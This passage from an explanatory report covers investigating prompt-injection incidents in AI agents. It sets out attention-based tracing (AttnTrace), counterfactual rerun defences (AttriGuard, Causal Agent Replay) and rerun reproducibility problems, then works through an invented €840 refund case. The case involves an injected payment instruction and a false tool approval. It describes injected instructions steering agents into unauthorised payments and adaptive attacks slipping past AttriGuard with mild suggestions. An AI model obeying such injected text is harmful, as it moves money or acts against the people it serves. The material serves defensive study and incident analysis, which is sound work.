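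Li and colleagues tested their graph on the agent platform OpenClaw, where it reconstructed four attack scenarios covering ten kinds of risk. They assume the software collecting the evidence is secure and accurate, so the graph offers no protection against missing or false records.

A graph can also make weak evidence look strong, because a link based on a guess looks the same as one based on a tool log. Wang and colleagues recommend labelling each link by its origin. The harness can record tool calls and replies, but a citation is only the agent's own claim. A causal link is almost always an inference and needs a test, such as rerunning the step without the suspected cause.

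### Tracing influence through attention

When a model writes a word, its attention heads give a weight to each earlier token. Passages with higher weights tend to have more influence on the word. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used these weights to find the passages behind a harmful answer.

Averaging the weights over a whole passage works poorly, because a few tokens receive most of the attention. Two hostile passages with the same aim also divide the attention between them, so each looks less important. AttnTrace therefore draws *B* random samples of the passages in the context and gives passage *t* the score

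α(*t*) = (1 ÷ *B*) × Σ *e*(*b*, *t*), summed over the samples *b* that contain *t*

where *e*(*b*, *t*) is the average attention on the five tokens in the passage that receive the most. By default there are 30 samples, each with 40% of the passages, and AttnTrace reports the five passages with the highest scores.

The table compares it with TracLLM, an earlier method that removes passages in different combinations and measures the effect. Precision is the share of reported passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages the method reported.

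| Test | AttnTrace precision and recall | Time per case | TracLLM precision and recall | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (HotpotQA) | 95%, 95% | 8 seconds | 80%, 80% | 135 seconds |
| Injected instructions (MuSiQue) | 99%, 81% | 22 seconds | 94%, 77% | 404 seconds |
| Injected instructions (NarrativeQA) | 96%, 85% | 44 seconds | 96%, 84% | 645 seconds |

The gain in speed is large everywhere, but the gain in accuracy on injected instructions is small.

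AttnTrace reports five passages even if only one or none of them is malicious. When the researchers inserted the MuSiQue instruction three times instead of five, precision fell to 69%. Splitting an instruction into four pieces lowered recall to between 77% and 87%. Reporting ten passages instead of five raised recall to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the reported passages were harmless.

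Companies that use a commercial model usually can't see its attention weights, so AttnTrace uses those of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, instead. It still found 92% of the injected passages when GPT-5 wrote the answers, but Llama's attention can't show what happened inside GPT-5. Better evidence came from deleting the five passages AttnTrace reported, which cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero.

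In the refund case, a high score would be hard to interpret. The refund policy and the approval tool's reply ought to influence the payment, so AttnTrace could rank both highly even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Running the decision again

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence of the same name that tests each tool call by changing the context and checking whether the agent still proposes the call. The defence works while the agent is running, but an investigator could apply the same test to a saved context.

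Removing a customer's letter would also remove the order number, and the assistant might then fail to pay without it. AttriGuard instead has a second model rewrite outside content so that it keeps the facts but no longer reads as a command. For example, an instruction to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains a request for one. The agent then chooses its next step again, with its earlier actions unchanged so that the two runs don't diverge. AttriGuard allows a call that reappears exactly and blocks one if the agent no longer uses that tool. If the agent uses the same tool but the details of the call differ, another model decides whether the call still serves the user's request.

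He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models, and none of four standard attacks succeeded against any of them. With AttriGuard, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 59.8% to 54.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points on travel tasks, which can take 18 tool calls. Each legitimate call must pass the test, so AttriGuard is more likely to block one by mistake in a long task. AttriGuard also roughly tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds for Gemini.

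Attackers who knew the defence and had 200 attempts succeeded in 4 of 61 cases against Gemini and 6 of 61 against Llama. All the successful attacks led the agent to visit a website that could plausibly have helped with its task. The attacker needed only a mild suggestion, so the rewriting had no command to weaken.

A false "approved" should pass the test for the same reason, and so should an old refund policy that still states its €1,000 limit as a fact. The letter is a likely cause if the payment disappears when the letter no longer reads as an instruction. Otherwise, the investigator still has to consider the other two faults.

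Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, give a further reason for caution, which is that legitimate tool data can also influence an action. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and a banking tool supplies her account number, the payment depends on the tool, but the user still chose Alice. They built 24 cases in which the only change was whether the user or a legitimate tool supplied one value. In all 24, a score comparing the user's influence with that of outside text moved towards "attack" when the tool supplied the value. On average, it moved further than when they replaced the action with an unauthorised one.

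Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard on these cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Unauthorised calls more often reappeared exactly in the second run, so fewer reached the final review. In a separate test on 14 complete tasks with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard cut the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 runs to 2. It can therefore be a useful defence, but an investigator should not treat a blocked call as proof of an injection.

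### When the original outcome does not recur

A removal test needs a control, which is a set of runs with nothing changed. Suppose an investigator deletes the letter, reruns the decision and finds that the assistant no longer pays. This does not establish that the letter caused the payment, because the assistant might also have held the payment in a rerun with the letter still there.

Yun and colleagues had one case suitable for such a test. The unauthorised action did not occur in the two runs without the suspect text or in the two control runs, so they concluded that they could not identify any effect of removing the text. Without the control runs, they might have blamed that text for the action. At the 12% error rate in the earlier replay example, the fault would appear in neither of two control runs 77% of the time, so a useful test may need hundreds of runs.

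*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses repeated runs to find the step that caused a failure. The software keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the model make one decision again, lets the run continue and counts how often the bad outcome follows. In Shah's example, an agent reads an injected instruction, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. The decision is the cause, even though the next step moves the money. Rerunning an early, irrelevant step can also change the outcome, because the model then makes every later decision again. Shah therefore selects the last step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference.

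Shah's method divides responsibility between two steps that cause a failure only together. In an artificial case of this kind, it gave the steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the correct total of 0.91. Shah checked the method only on artificial cases with known answers and used mock tools in the demonstrations, so its accuracy on real incidents is uncertain.

A rerun can also start from a state that differs from the original without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states in a simulation that used a fixed program in place of a language model and had tools that sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed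 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

Agreement between reruns therefore doesn't show that they match the incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone making a causal claim to measure how well unchanged reruns match the original. A company that rents a model may not be able to repeat a run exactly, but it can compare how often each outcome occurs.

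A text can affect an assistant both directly and through changes it has already caused. If a letter led the assistant to save a false note, deleting only the letter leaves the note in place and may make the letter look harmless. To measure the letter's full effect, the investigator has to rerun the assistant without the letter, starting from before the assistant read it.

### Four records of the €840 refund

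Suppose the retailer has these four records of the payment, all invented:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Context before the payment | A letter with an instruction to pay without approval (in-1), a policy with a €500 limit (in-2) and a tool reply of "approved" (in-3) |
| Bindings | in-1 is the customer's letter, in-2 is the 2026 policy and in-3 is the approval tool's reply about refund 1042 |
| Payment call | Refund 1042, €840, citing in-2 and in-3 |
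| Managers' own approval record | No approval for refund 1042 |

The context and the bindings rule out the old policy. If the search had returned it, the context would contain a €1,000 limit and in-2 would be the 2024 version. Of the four records, only the managers' record shows that the approval was false. If the tool had returned "not approved", the letter would have been the most likely cause.

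But the letter's instruction and the false approval were both in the context, so no record can show which of them led to the payment. The assistant cited the approval and not the letter. This counts for something, but it is only the assistant's own account. The investigator therefore reruns the decision on a copy of the system that moves no money, using four versions of the context with 200 runs each:

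| Letter | Payments when the tool replies "approved" | Payments when the tool replies "not approved" |
|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 194 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Without the instruction | 193 of 200 | 2 of 200 |

The control, with the instruction and the false approval both present, reproduces the payment in 97% of runs. Correcting the tool's reply lowers this to 12%. If *p*₁ is the payment rate with the suspected cause and *p*₀ the rate without it, the share of payments that depended on that cause is at least

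(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁ = (0.97 − 0.12) ÷ 0.97 ≈ 88%

Removing the letter's instruction while the reply is still "approved" makes a difference of only one payment, which is well within chance. The investigator can then write the finding at three strengths:

| Strength | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Established | The assistant had the current policy, received a false "approved" and paid €840 | All four records |
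| Supported | The false approval caused the payment | The reruns, and the assistant's citation of the reply |
| Undetermined | Why the tool returned "approved", and whether the letter contributed to this payment | No record or test settles either point |

The findings described as "established" depend on the records being authentic and complete. The causal finding is weaker because the reruns measure what the assistant tends to do, not what happened inside the model on the day. The approval tool's log might show whether the tool fetched another refund's record or somebody altered its reply. More reruns could make the estimate of the letter's usual effect more precise, but they couldn't settle whether the letter contributed to this payment.

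The retailer should still fix the system's weakness to instructions in letters. When the tool correctly returned "not approved", the letter's instruction raised the rate of wrongful payments from 1% to 12%.
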